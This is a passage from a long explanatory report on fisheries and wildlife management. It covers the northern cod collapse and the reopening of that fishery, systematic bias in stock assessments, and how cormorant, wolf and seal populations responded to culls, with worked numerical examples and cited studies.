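The department at first blamed "ecological factors", above all extremely cold water in 1991. Hutchings and his colleague Ransom Myers found that the water at a measuring station near St. John's was unusually cold that year at the surface, but not at depths of 50 to 175 metres. They also found longer and colder spells between the mid-19th and early 20th centuries, with no comparable damage to catches. A reconstruction of catches since 1508, which Hutchings published in 2021 with Rebecca Schijns, Rainer Froese and Daniel Pauly, supports this finding. In 1992, however, NAFO's scientists had reported that the deeper layers had been cooling since the mid-1980s and that the mass of water below freezing point was close to its largest recorded extent. They also found that fewer young cod joined the stock when that mass was large, though they had only 11 years of data.

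A shortage of young fish is the easiest explanation to test. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman studied six Canadian cod stocks and compared the size of the cohorts that should have supplied the spawners at the time of the collapse with that of earlier cohorts. They found no difference, and their data would almost certainly have revealed an overall drop of 20%. The young fish had therefore arrived, and something killed them before or soon after they matured. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Hutchings (1996) concluded that excessive fishing was the only significant cause.

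The rival account is that natural deaths rose sharply. The department's current model, which estimates natural and fishing deaths separately, estimates that natural mortality was below 0.4 before the collapse and peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94, a rate at which 92% of the fish would die in a year without any fishing. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991, and the cod became thinner and smaller for their age, as starving fish would.

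Surveys can show that cod have disappeared, but not whether fishing or natural causes killed them. The 1992 VPA could not separate these causes either, because it assumed a constant rate of natural mortality. NAFO's scientists noticed that their estimates of fishing mortality did not fit the declining effort of Canadian trawlers, and suggested that natural deaths might have risen in 1991 or that cod had moved away. The newer model relies on tags and on assumed upper and lower bounds for the true catch. If boats killed more fish than those bounds allow, the model will count some of them as natural deaths. This may have happened, since European vessels reported catching 24,464 tonnes in 1991, while Canadian surveillance estimated their catch at 41,900. In an independent analysis in 2019, George Rose and Carl Walters concluded that unreported catches could account for much of the supposed natural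 mortality.

The best evidence available for the roles of fishing and food shortage is their timing. In the model that estimates both fishing and natural mortality, fishing mortality is still the higher of the two for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s, so fishing had depleted the stock before the capelin collapsed. After the closure, natural mortality was higher. The stock kept falling until 1995 with little legal fishing, and it stayed low into the 2000s. Overfishing explains why the stock was so vulnerable in 1991, and a lack of food probably helps to explain how far it fell afterwards and why it recovered so slowly. It remains uncertain how many of the deaths in the worst years were natural.

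### A new model and a lower limit

That uncertainty also affected the decision to reopen the fishery. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's model had covered only the years since 1983. The department's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) describes how a scientific review in October 2023 extended the model back to 1954 using older catch and tagging records, added surveys of juvenile cod, and used capelin numbers to predict part of the natural mortality.

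The reviewers also tried to include harp seals, which some in the industry want to cull to help the cod. In two versions of the model, seals appeared to affect juvenile cod. The reviewers left seals out because the apparent effect followed changes in climate too closely and they could not resolve doubts about the data on what seals eat.

Earlier work, including the reconstruction of catches since 1508, had suggested that the stock was at least as large in the 1950s as in the 1960s. With the longer series, the new model instead estimates that the stock grew from the mid-1950s.

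The limit changed much more. The old limit was the average spawning biomass of the 1980s, the last period in which the stock produced moderate numbers of young. The new one is 40% of the biomass at maximum sustainable yield, calculated from average conditions since 1954. Canada calls a stock below its limit "critical", and one between the limit and a higher reference point "cautious".

For 2021, the old model had estimated a spawning biomass of 411,000 tonnes, or 0.52 times the limit. The new model estimated 368,000 tonnes, or 1.16 times the limit, with a 29% chance that the stock was below it. The number of cod had not risen. Dividing biomass by status gives an old limit of about 790,000 tonnes and a new one of about 317,000. (The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) describes the old limit as roughly 40% higher than the new one,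 but these figures make it two and a half times as high.)

There is a good argument for the lower limit. A limit should mark the point where serious harm begins, and the reviewers found no clear stock size below which the production of young breaks down. Rice argues that changes in the ocean had put the old rebuilding target out of reach. But the limit depends on the biomass at MSY, the stock size that gives the largest lasting catch. When more fish die naturally, that biomass is usually smaller and the limit falls with it, so a stock's status can improve because conditions for it have become worse.

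Sherrylynn Rowe, a fisheries scientist at Memorial University in Newfoundland, called the model "wonderful" in testimony published by openparliament.ca, but she questioned how well it separates natural deaths from fishing deaths, given its assumptions about true catches and how often fishers report tags.

### Reopened at 18,000 tonnes

In March 2024 a technical briefing by Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024) reported that the stock had not grown since 2016 and had a moderately high risk of declining over the next three years, even without fishing. Researchers writing in The Conversation put the risk at 62–76%, depending on the catch. A note to the minister on 6 May advised against raising the quota or letting offshore vessels back in, according to a CBC report republished by Saving Seafood (2024). On 26 June the minister nevertheless ended the moratorium, raised the Canadian quota to 18,000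 tonnes from 13,000 the year before, and gave 6% of it to the offshore fleet (Government of Canada, 2024).

Noel Cadigan, who had developed the department's earlier cod model, said the news "baffled" him. Other scientists said the government had ignored its own guidelines. The province's six Liberal members of Parliament had pressed for the change, while the union representing inshore crews asked the government to reverse it.

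According to the same note to the minister, reopening would still comply with the Fisheries Act. In its *Question Period Note* (2024), the department said that it had weighed the science along with the views of interested groups and the needs of coastal communities, and that other "cautious" groundfish stocks also have commercial fisheries. The small size of the quota is a better defence of the decision. It was about 6% of the estimated biomass, according to The Conversation, while boats had taken more than half of the biomass in some years before the collapse. Inshore crews had also fished for cod in most years of the "moratorium", so the decision mainly enlarged an existing small fishery.

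### Declared healthy

In 2025 the government raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) estimated a spawning biomass of 524,000 tonnes, twice the limit, but found that the stock had not grown since 2017 and that no catch level, even zero, made growth likely. That September the department set the boundary of the "healthy" zone at 80% of the biomass at maximum sustainable yield. The conservation group Oceans North pointed out in *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) that this boundary was about 270,000 tonnes below the old critical limit.

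The next assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), estimated 542,000 tonnes and a 70% chance that the stock was healthy. In June 2026 the government raised the quota by 55%, to 59,000 tonnes. The limits in the table are calculated from the published ratios, and the last column applies the old limit throughout.

| Year and assessment | Spawning biomass (tonnes) | Limit (tonnes, approximate) | Biomass ÷ limit | Biomass ÷ old limit |
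|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, old model | 411,000 | 790,000 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2021, new model | 368,000 | 317,000 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| 2025, assessed in 2025 | 524,000 | 259,000 | 2.02 | 0.66 |
| 2026, assessed in 2026 | 542,000 | 238,000 | 2.28 | 0.69 |

The limit fell by a quarter after 2023 without any decision to lower it, because each assessment recalculated the biomass at MSY. Under the 2023 review's limit of 317,000 tonnes, the stock in 2026 would be at 1.7 times the limit and still "cautious", since the healthy zone begins at twice the limit. This comparison is rough, because each limit is meant to be compared with biomass estimates from the same model run. But the department acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the change in biomass supports.

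Estimates of past biomass have also changed. The 2025 assessment put spawning biomass in 2022 at 541,000 tonnes, with a 95% range of 433,000 to 677,000. A year later the estimate for 2022 was 284,000 tonnes, and its range of 198,000 to 410,000 did not overlap with the earlier one.

The main change between them was the removal of tagging data collected since 2020. When fishers return few tags, the model estimates that boats are catching a small share of the stock, and therefore that the stock is large. Tag returns had not risen with catches. Fishers may have become less willing to report tags, in which case the earlier estimates were too high. Another possible explanation is that more cod now live in northern waters where scientists tag few of them. The department called the removal an interim measure and said that the cause needs further investigation.

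Some of the improvement was probably real. In 2024 and 2025, capelin were near their highest level since the collapse, although Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) puts them at only about 20% of their earlier biomass. Estimated natural mortality of cod was down to 0.26 in 2025, and the fish were in better condition than before 2020. The model now shows spawning biomass rising from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, but the evidence for the latest rise is weaker than usual because the research vessels did not complete the 2025 survey.

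Defenders of the new quota point to the low harvest rate. Tyler Eddy of Memorial University said in *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) that crews were taking 5–7% of the stock a year, compared with a common standard of about 20%. His figure fits the 2025 catch, but the full 2026 quota is about 11% of the estimated spawning biomass, close to the 12% that the fishers' union cited in VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone'* (2026). If the true biomass were half the estimate, the quota would be about 22% of it.

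The department's nearest projection assumes removals of 64,301 tonnes a year from all sources. It gives a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5% chance that it will be below the limit. The forecasts are no steadier than past estimates. In 2025 the department estimated a 59% chance of decline over three years with no fishing, and in 2026 it lowered that to 21%.

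## How often stock assessments err, and how much is the fault of politics

Canada's estimate of how much northern cod there was in 2022 fell by nearly half from one assessment to the next. Few revisions are that large, but most assessments revise earlier estimates, because each new year of catches and surveys also adds evidence about previous years. If the errors were random, revisions would raise estimates about as often as they lower them. For some stocks, revisions almost always lower them, so the quotas based on the first estimates look too high in hindsight.

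### Measuring the revisions

Scientists call a consistent revision of past estimates in one direction a retrospective pattern. To look for one, they drop the latest year of data and run the model again, then drop another year, and so on. They compare each run's estimate for its final year with the full model's estimate for that same year. Mohn's rho, named after the fisheries scientist Robert Mohn, is the average relative difference. The figures below are for an invented stock.

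| Last year of shortened record | Estimate from shortened record | Estimate from full record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 120 | 100 | +20% |
| 2022 | 110 | 88 | +25% |
| 2023 | 104 | 80 | +30% |
| 2024 | 90 | 72 | +25% |
| 2025 | 84 | 70 | +20% |

The differences average 24%, so rho is 0.24. If the full record ends in 2026 with an estimate of 62, a manager who expects the same error again can divide that by 1.24 and base the quota on 50. *A closed-loop simulation framework and indicator approach* (Huynh, Legault and colleagues, 2022) cites a rule of thumb that rho should stay below 0.20 to 0.30, depending on the species' life history. Reviewers typically reject assessments with severe patterns.

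A large rho is a sign that the model is wrong somewhere, but it does not identify the fault. The usual explanations are a change in natural mortality, misreported catches, and a survey that has become better or worse at catching fish, and all three can produce the same pattern. Suppose that 140 million fish of one age are alive, boats report catching 40 million, and the model assumes a fifth of the rest die naturally. A year later, the model recalculates the original number by dividing the new survey's estimate of survivors by 0.8 and adding the reported catch.

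| Hidden problem | True number (millions) | First estimate | Estimate a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boats really caught 60 million | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| Two fifths died naturally | 140 | 140 | 115 |
| Survey counts a quarter too many | 140 | 175 | 165 |

The revision lowers the estimate in all three rows, but brings it closer to the truth only in the last. In the first two, the original estimate was right and the revision introduced the error.

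Scientists face this problem with cod in the Gulf of Maine, off New England. Huynh and colleagues could remove most of the retrospective pattern by assuming either that boats had caught 2.25 times the reported amount since 2009 or that natural mortality had risen from 0.2 to 0.45, or by combining smaller changes in both. For pollock in the same region, they looked at the survey instead, because large pollock can outswim the trawl. Better enforcement might end misreporting but would not reduce natural deaths.

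### A comparison of 230 stocks

Mohn's rho tests one model against itself. *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries* (Edgar, Bates and colleagues, 2024) compared the assessments that agencies had actually used, so the differences include changes of model as well as new data. It compared 756 estimates of spawning biomass, each for the final year of an older assessment, with the latest assessment's estimate for the same year. The sample covered 230 stocks, including most of the world's largest fisheries. To put large and small stocks on one scale, the researchers divided each estimate by the stock's highest biomass on record, so a value of 0.4 means 40% of the historical peak.

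The older assessments overstated this relative size by 11.5% on average. They were too high for 152 stocks and too low for 77. Individual errors were often much larger. Of the older values, 17% were more than one and a half times the latest ones, and 8.5% were more than double.

The overstatement was worst for depleted stocks. Edgar and colleagues classed a stock as overfished below 0.4 and collapsed below 0.1. In their statistical model, after 14 years of hindsight, the estimate for a stock at the collapse threshold halves, while the estimate for one at its historical peak rises by 23%. Bias was also larger in fast-warming seas and for stocks with short records. The team found no sign that newer assessments were less biased.

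Most of the error was in the final year of each assessment, which is the year managers rely on to set a quota. Overestimating that year can make a stable stock seem to grow. If a stock has stayed at 20 for years but the assessment puts the last year at 26, the graph ends with a 30% rise. The next assessment corrects that year to 20 but may overestimate the new final year in the same way. Edgar and colleagues call these rises phantom recoveries. A manager who believes one overestimates the stock and wrongly thinks it is growing.

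They then asked how many stocks had collapsed without anyone noticing. The latest assessments put 13 of the 230 below 0.1. The team corrected each stock's latest value for the bias found in its older assessments, scaled to the revision expected after ten more years. A stock now at 0.15 whose assessments tend to be 1.6 times too high would drop to about 0.09 and count as collapsed. The team adjusted stocks with a record of underestimation upward. After the correction, 24 stocks were below 0.1, an increase of 85%. The number below 0.2, where a stock may start to produce too few young, rose from 41 to 53.

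Froese and Pauly (2024) overstate the second result in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary published with the study, by writing that 29% of the stocks FAO classes as "maximally sustainably fished" are really overfished. The 29% is the increase from 41 to 53 stocks, a difference of 12 out of 230.

Froese and Pauly's explanation of the bias is more useful. They argue that standard models overestimate how productive a depleted stock is, because these models typically predict that 20–40% of maximum biomass is enough to support the largest sustainable catch. A simple two-parameter model matched records from nearly 100 stocks better than a widely used complex one, especially at low stock sizes. This comparison comes from earlier work led by Froese, so an independent test would make it more convincing. Froese and Pauly also ask why agencies that knew of a strong bias, as in North Sea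 sole, did not correct for it.

### Is the latest estimate the right one?

Edgar and colleagues use the latest assessment as their benchmark because it draws on the longest record and the most knowledge. Steven Cadrin, a stock assessment scientist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, called the findings "invalid", partly because newer estimates may be just as wrong as older ones. His comment appeared in a New York Times article, which West Hawaii Today republished as *Counting all the fish in the sea may be even trickier* (2024). Cadrin later published a paper, *Misinterpreting retrospective inconsistency in fishery stock assessment* (2025). When another year of data arrives, today's benchmark becomes an old estimate, and the same method may then classify it as biased.

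The objection is sound, as the hidden catches in the invented example show, but random errors would not produce twice as many downward revisions as upward ones across 229 stocks. Either the older estimates were too high or the newer ones are too low, and either way the models have a systematic fault. The true bias could exceed 11.5% if old and new assessments share the same optimistic assumption.

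The result for depleted stocks is weaker, because the way the team sorted the stocks can create it. Suppose many stocks were all really at 0.45, and each assessment came out at 0.35 or 0.55 by chance. Stocks whose latest assessment was 0.35 would count as overfished, but their older assessments would average 0.45 and so seem to have been 29% too high. For stocks now assessed at 0.55, the older assessments would seem 18% too low. This pattern resembles what Edgar and colleagues found, even though none of the imaginary assessments is biased. The apparent bias would also grow with the time between assessments, because assessments made close together share most of their data and so most of their errors.

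The team checked the sorting by classifying stocks according to their status five years before the final assessment year, and the results changed little. This makes chance a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because an assessment that is too low in one year is usually too low in the years around it. Sorting cannot explain the 11.5%, because that figure is an average over all the stocks.

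*How consistent is the advice from stock assessments?* (Bi and colleagues, 2022) found little evidence of bias in a similar worldwide comparison. Final-year estimates were not consistently higher or lower than later estimates of the same quantities. But extreme values tended to move back towards the mean in later assessments, as they would if chance had made them extreme. If Edgar and colleagues had sorted their stocks by the first estimate instead of the last, this tendency would have made the first estimates for the most depleted stocks look too low.

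The count of 24 collapsed stocks can't be scaled up to the world either, because the sample is unrepresentative. Edgar and colleagues acknowledge that it consists of unusually well-documented and well-managed stocks. The correction also assumes that each stock's past bias will continue, which is doubtful where part of that bias was chance. The evidence that assessments are unreliable in their final year is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of hidden collapses.

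Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, told the Times that many managers already look back at past errors and correct for them. But *Retrospective forecasting*, a study of New England groundfish, tested several corrections and found that the remaining bias in the projections was too large to ignore.

### Second looks at bad news

Assessments can also become biased without any fault in the models. Suppose scientists assess 100 stocks honestly, and 50 of the resulting catch limits are too high and 50 too low. Managers ask for a second look at the ten most pessimistic results, all of which were too low. The new assessments are just as honest, so about five of them come out too high, leaving about 55 limits too high and 45 too low.

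William Satterthwaite, who works at the US fisheries agency, NOAA, simulated this practice in *The reproducibility crisis meets stock assessment science* (2023). He compares it to "p-hacking", in which researchers run many statistical tests and report only the significant ones. He generated two million assessments with a typical spread of error. Part of each error belonged to the stock and stayed the same in a repeat assessment. The rest came from choices about data and models and was drawn again each time.

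Repeating assessments at random had no effect on the overall result, while repeating the worst overestimates and underestimates made the set slightly more accurate. Repeating only the most pessimistic assessments raised the catch limits. US managers often cut a catch limit by about 6% to lower the chance of exceeding the true limit from 50% to 45%. Repeating only about a tenth of the assessments was enough to cancel that cut if most of the error came from the choices made in each assessment, or about a fifth if half of it did.

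These results assume that reviewers can pick out the least accurate assessments. Their skill at this is limited, so Satterthwaite expects the real effect to lie between the random and skilful cases. He concludes that this effect is unlikely to fundamentally undermine scientific advice.

Satterthwaite also gives reasons to think that the selection happens. When the Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fisheries off the US west coast, considered a simpler type of assessment, someone suggested accepting its favourable results but not using it to declare a stock overfished. A voting member of the council later said it was logical for pessimistic assessments to get more attention. Surprisingly good results have also received extra scrutiny, and nobody has measured how often each occurs. His main remedy is to settle the data and the standards of review before anyone knows the result.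 The US mid-Atlantic council reconsiders scientific advice only if someone finds new data or an error.

### Quotas above the advice

A rival diagnosis is that the advice is usually good enough and that ministers ignore it. Where the advised catch is the target harvest rate multiplied by the estimated stock, a simple equation separates the two faults:

actual rate ÷ target rate = (catch ÷ advised catch) × (estimated stock ÷ true stock)

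The first bracket measures how far catches exceed the advice, which depends mainly on politics and enforcement. The second measures the error in the assessment. If boats catch 20% more than advised from a stock that scientists have overestimated by 10%, the harvest rate is 32% above the target.

For north-east Atlantic mackerel, the ratio of the catch to the catch ICES advised has averaged 1.39 since 2010. It was about 1.3 in 2025 and is expected to be about 2.3 in 2026, after ICES cut its advised catch by 70%. When the states set their quotas, they had forecasts showing that a catch that large would probably leave the stock below its limit, so they could not blame an optimistic model.

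The United Kingdom, Norway, the European Union and the other claimants disagree about how to share the mackerel catch, and a better count of the fish would not settle that dispute. A state that cuts its own quota bears the whole loss, while any extra fish are available to everyone.

In New England's groundfish fishery, by contrast, overfishing continued even though the industry obeyed its catch limits. Wiedenmann and Jensen, in *Uncertainty in Stock Assessments Impacts Harvest Rates*, found that since 2004 catches had averaged 29% below target, yet harvest rates had been 151% above target. Dividing 2.51 by 0.71 suggests that the catch targets were about three and a half times too high. This figure is rough, because it combines averages across stocks and relies on later assessments for the true harvest rates. Several errors contributed, but the largest was overestimating abundance.

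For northern cod, the advised catch was already too high, and actual catches in 1989 and 1990 were nearly double it. Across the 230 stocks in the comparison by Edgar and colleagues, the average assessment error was about a tenth. That is much smaller than the excess in the mackerel catch, but the error is larger for some depleted stocks.

The two faults also make each other worse, because hidden catches distort the next assessment and an optimistic assessment gives a minister a respectable reason to avoid cutting the quota.

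### Waiting for certainty

Real uncertainty in a stock assessment can become a reason for delay. Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters (1993), in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation*, argued that the prospect of wealth gives an industry political power, which it uses to press for more exploitation. Because scientists can't run controlled experiments on whole fisheries, and natural ups and downs hide the early effects of overfishing, they seldom agree until the damage is severe. Investment also rises more easily than it falls, since companies buy boats and build factories in good years, then ask the government in bad years to protect the jobs that depend on them. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters advised governments to act before scientists reach a consensus, and warned that calls for more research may be delaying tactics.

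For the invented stock with a quota of 10 and a true growth rate of 0.36, delay means the quota must be cut further. Cutting it to 9 after the first year, when the stock is just below 50, would stop the decline. A minister who wants to see a 30% fall before acting, because surveys are noisy, will wait 13 years. By then the quota must drop to about 8 just to keep the stock at 34, and lower still to rebuild it.

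Hilborn was more optimistic by 2020. In *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status*, he and many colleagues examined assessed stocks that supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were increasing and had reached proposed target levels. Regions with less developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance of these stocks. The recovery of the assessed stocks suggests that political pressure does not always override scientific advice.

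Froese and Pauly suspect that phantom recoveries distorted the results of studies of this kind. Figures from Edgar and colleagues allow a rough check. In the latest assessments, average relative stock size fell from 0.50 in 1980 to 0.35 in 2006, then rose to 0.47 in 2017. If the 2017 value is too high by 11.5%, the average overestimate, the true figure is about 0.42, and more than half of the recovery remains. But the latest assessments put the 2007 average at 0.35, while assessments more than eight years older had put it at 0.48. Lowering the 2017 figure by that much would wipe out the recovery, though the older assessments cover a somewhat different set of stocks.

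Edgar and colleagues also report that the recent rise came from sustainable stocks, while overfished ones stayed low. That is partly because a stock that recovered past 0.4 is grouped with the sustainable ones.

Assessment error is less likely to explain the contrast between well-managed and poorly managed regions, since an error of 11.5% is small beside a twofold difference in abundance. The contrast does not prove that the models made the difference, because countries that can afford regular assessments can usually also afford patrols, inspectors and support for idle crews. Hilborn told the Times that about half of the world's fish stocks have no assessment. Some of the most troubled fisheries, in countries such as India and Indonesia, lack thorough assessments.

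## How a culled population responds

Even with a perfect count of the animals, a manager cannot predict from population size alone how the survivors of a cull will fare, because two populations of the same size can respond to the same cull in opposite ways.

Suppose a population has 100 birds in autumn, and 40 normally die over the winter. Hunters shoot 20 that autumn. If each of the other 80 faces the same risk as before, 32 die and 48 reach the spring, compared with 60 in a year without shooting. Ecologists call this additive mortality, because the cull adds to the natural deaths. But if the 40 birds normally starve because there is only enough food for 60, then 20 of the remaining 80 starve, and 60 reach the spring as usual. This is compensatory mortality, because fewer natural deaths make up for the shooting.

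Suppose 100 birds enter winter and there is food for 60. If s is the share that survives a normal winter and h is the share shot beforehand, the share that survives both is s(1 − h) when mortality is additive and s when compensation is complete. Compensation can't be complete once hunters shoot more than 40 birds, because fewer than 60 are then left to feed. A manager who wants 48 birds in spring must shoot 20 in the additive case and 52 in the compensatory one. Most populations probably lie between the two, and survivors may also make up losses later by breeding more.

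### The English cormorant cull

Great cormorants, which are large fish-eating birds, have wintered on English lakes and rivers in growing numbers since the 1980s, and anglers complain that they empty fisheries. At first the government let fishery owners shoot a few, mainly to make scaring more effective, and the owners killed about 200 a year. In autumn 2004 it raised the limit to 2,000 a year, with up to 3,000 a year allowed in the first few years.

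The minister, Ben Bradshaw, refused to put cormorants on the general licence that lets landowners shoot pigeons. According to Hansard (2004), he told Parliament that England had just over 11,000 cormorants, too few for a general cull. The government's modellers started from about 28,400. Killing 2,000 birds would remove 18% of the population by Bradshaw's figure, but 7% by the modellers' figure.

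The model, which Smith, Parrott and Robertson (2008), in *Managing wildlife populations with uncertainty*, later published, used winter counts by volunteers. The volunteers visit only some wetlands, so Smith and colleagues scaled the counts up using a broader survey from 2002/03. They then estimated how the population's growth changed with its size. The basic equation is:

next winter's population = growth factor × this winter's population − birds shot

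In the simplest of the model's five versions, the yearly growth factor is 1.271 − 0.0000107N, where N is the number of birds. A population of 15,000 grows by 11% in a year, while one of 25,000 hardly grows. Those rates already include the usual 200 deaths from shooting. If people shoot 1,300 birds a year instead, the formula has the population settling at about 20,000. Under the formula, the population can replace at most about 1,900 shot birds a year, slightly below the long-term limit of 2,000.

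Smith and colleagues preferred a version of the model that also included uncertainty about the strength of density dependence. They ran it 10,000 times for each level of shooting. With 1,300 birds shot a year, the median population in 2007 was 9% below its 1999–2003 average, and the risk that the population would halve within three years rose from 15% to 23%.

They also tried a version with no density dependence, which looked more optimistic because it extended the growth of earlier years into the future. Even with 3,000 birds shot a year, it projected a 2007 population 2% above the 1999–2003 average, which they took as further support for the policy. But the simulations began in 2004 with far more birds than that average, so the projected population fell by roughly a sixth in three years.

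### Finding density dependence in counts

Smith and colleagues estimated density dependence from the counts alone by checking whether growth was slower after winters with many birds. Errors in the counts can produce the same pattern. The invented population below grows by 5% every year, however crowded it is, but observers alternately count 10% too many and 10% too few.

| Year | True number | Count | Apparent growth by next year |
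|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | −14% |
| 2 | 105 | 95 | +28% |
| 3 | 110 | 121 | −14% |
| 4 | 116 | 104 | +28% |
| 5 | 122 | 134 | – |

Because of counting errors, an unusually high count tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low count by a higher one. An analyst who treated the counts as exact could find strong density dependence in a population that has none, and so expect it to recover quickly from a cull.

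In *Assessing the impact of culling on population size* (2008), Rhys Green, of the University of Cambridge and the bird charity RSPB, criticised a study that modelled the effect of culling cormorants. His simulations showed that nobody could reliably estimate the strength of density dependence from the cormorant counts without allowing for count error, and he did not think this could be done properly. Because the usual methods tend to overestimate density dependence, a culled population is likely to fall faster than the model predicts, and may keep falling instead of settling at a lower level. Green concluded that the study was not a sound basis for decisions.

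He also thought the version without density dependence understated the uncertainty, because it ignored the possibility that growth was changing over time for other reasons. Cormorant numbers had levelled off by about 2000. If crowding was the cause, shooting some birds would help the rest, but if the cause was a lasting change in conditions unrelated to crowding, shooting would kill birds that the population could no longer replace.

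Smith and colleagues defended their approach by arguing that cormorants are large and easy to count, and that corrections to the data had changed the index very little. They also cited other researchers who had found density dependence in European cormorants using records of individual birds' survival. Their model treated shooting as additive within each winter, which is the pessimistic assumption, and the government would rerun it every year with new counts.

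Two predictions also support the preferred version of the model, but less strongly than they seem to. For the first winter of heavier shooting, it predicted a population 10% below the 2003/04 peak, and the counts showed a fall of 6%. For the second, it predicted 15% and the counts showed 17%. The model with density dependence predicted a loss of nearly 1,800 birds in the first year even if shooting stayed at 200, because it put the 2003/04 population above carrying capacity. But if observers had counted too many birds that winter, later counts would probably have been lower anyway.

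### What the cormorants did

Defra's *Review of fish eating birds policy* (2013), by the environment department, published the kills alongside revised population estimates.

| Winter | Birds licensed | Birds shot | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003/04 | 790 | 570 | 24,522 |
| 2004/05 | 1,972 | 1,299 | 22,659 |
| 2005/06 | 2,529 | 1,603 | 20,457 |
| 2006/07 | 2,178 | 1,458 | 21,024 |
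| 2007/08 | 1,598 | 1,227 | 22,423 |
| 2008/09 | 1,908 | 1,590 | 23,231 |
| 2009/10 | 2,133 | 1,643 | 20,796 |
| 2010/11 | 2,262 | 1,798 | 24,758 |

In the seven winters after the change of policy, people shot 10,618 cormorants, and the estimated population ended about where it had started. The estimate fell at first, but even that decline is uncertain because the 95% ranges overlap. *Production of Representative Cormorant Population Trends with Confidence Limits* (Chamberlain, Austin and colleagues, 2012) gave ranges of about 21,100 to 27,500 birds for 2003/04 and 17,300 to 23,100 for 2005/06.

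The revised estimates are better than the old index because they correct for habitats that volunteers rarely visit. However, the correction relies on the same 2002/03 survey, which covered about 700 of its 1,500 target squares. Austin and Burton (2014), in *Notes on the WeBS-Defra Annual Cormorant Index*, warn that nobody knows whether cormorants have changed their use of those habitats since then. They estimate that repeating the survey would cost around £100,000.

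The government's modellers responded to the criticism by dropping density dependence altogether. Their new model started from the lower estimates, ran to 2020 and produced a much worse forecast. The simulated population stayed stable only if people shot about 870 birds a year. At 3,000 a year, the temporary limit from 2004, it had about a 75% chance of dying out by 2020.

The new model is probably too pessimistic, since people had been shooting about 1,500 birds a year without a clear decline. Defra accepted that bias as a safety margin. It kept the limit at around 2,000 and relied on yearly reviews to lower it if numbers fell. Those reviews are slow, because the counts take time to compile and the effect of a winter's shooting reaches the model two years late. With 4,000 birds shot a year, the simulated population had about a 25% chance of dying out, even with a rule that stopped all shooting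 when the population fell below roughly 15,000.

None of this shows whether the deaths were additive. A population that would otherwise have grown by 4–6% a year, as cormorants had, could lose 1,500 birds to additive shooting and stay roughly level. A crowded population that replaced most of its losses would also stay roughly level. Defra noted that the extra shooting was enough to explain the slower growth after 2004, but could not show that it was the cause.

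In *Licensed control does not reduce local Cormorant Phalacrocorax carbo population size*, Chamberlain, Austin and colleagues compared cormorant counts between 2001 and 2009 at 695 inland wetland sites, 167 of which had shooting within 5 kilometres. Where shooting took place, it killed about a third of the estimated local population each year on average, but it had no clear effect on the next winter's count. Where they did find a link, heavier shooting mostly went with faster population growth, perhaps because fishery owners ask for licences when cormorants are already increasing.

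Newcomers may have replaced the dead birds. That would keep local counts up, but it would not compensate for the deaths nationally, because each newcomer has left somewhere else. Most shooting also took place on small waters where the volunteers do not count birds.

The long-term trend at least rules out the worst forecasts for the cull as it was carried out. JNCC's *Official statistic on provisional Cormorant population indices* (2026), from the UK government's conservation advisers, shows that the English index rose by 58% in the 25 years to 2024/25 and by 19% in the last ten, though it has recently levelled off. By contrast, Smith and colleagues report that managers of a double-crested cormorant cull on the St Lawrence estuary in Quebec stopped shooting after four of the five planned years because numbers had fallen faster than their model predicted.

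### Wisconsin's wolves and the unrecorded dead

The cormorant model at least had a fairly complete record of licensed kills, but in Wisconsin, scientists disagree about both how many wolves people killed and how the surviving wolves responded. The US government ended federal protection for most grey wolves in January 2021, and a court ordered the state to hold a hunt that winter. Wisconsin set a quota of 200 wolves and reserved 81 for the Ojibwe tribes, leaving 119 for other hunters. In less than three days in February, those hunters killed 218, 83% more than their share.

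Adrian Treves and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison estimated that the wolf population fell by 27–33% in a year, from at least 1,034 in April 2020 to between 695 and 751 in April 2021. Their figure includes about 100 unrecorded deaths, which they attributed mainly to poachers who hid the evidence. They based this on earlier studies in which radio-collared wolves disappeared more often when the government relaxed protection.

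The state's Department of Natural Resources estimated a smaller decline, from 1,126 wolves in the winter of the hunt to 972 a year later, or 14%. The margins of error around its two estimates overlap. Treves and his colleagues estimated the population just after the hunt, before that spring's pups were born, while the state's second figure includes pups that survived to the next winter. For both figures to be right, the population would have had to grow by at least 29% between April and winter, which would be fast for a population that had just lost many adults in the breeding season.

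Supporters of legal hunting often argue that it reduces poaching, in which case legal kills would partly replace illegal ones. If poaching rises when protection ends, as the collar studies suggest, a quota understates how many wolves people will kill. The 100 extra deaths are an inference, but leaving them out means assuming there were none.

### Killing the wrong seals

Numbers can also keep rising after a cull because people killed too few animals, or the wrong ones. In 1963, to help fisheries, a British committee recommended killing pups to cut the grey seal populations of Orkney and the Farne Islands by a quarter. DeMaster and Sisson report in *Pros and cons of pinniped management along the North American coast* that the populations continued to grow despite several culls.

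Killing pups is an inefficient way to shrink a seal population. Many would have died young anyway, and the rest would not have bred for years. If half of all pups normally die in their first year, killing 100 removes only 50 future yearlings, even when the deaths are fully additive. The cull also leaves every breeding female alive to have another pup. Continued growth during a pup cull is therefore poor evidence of compensation.

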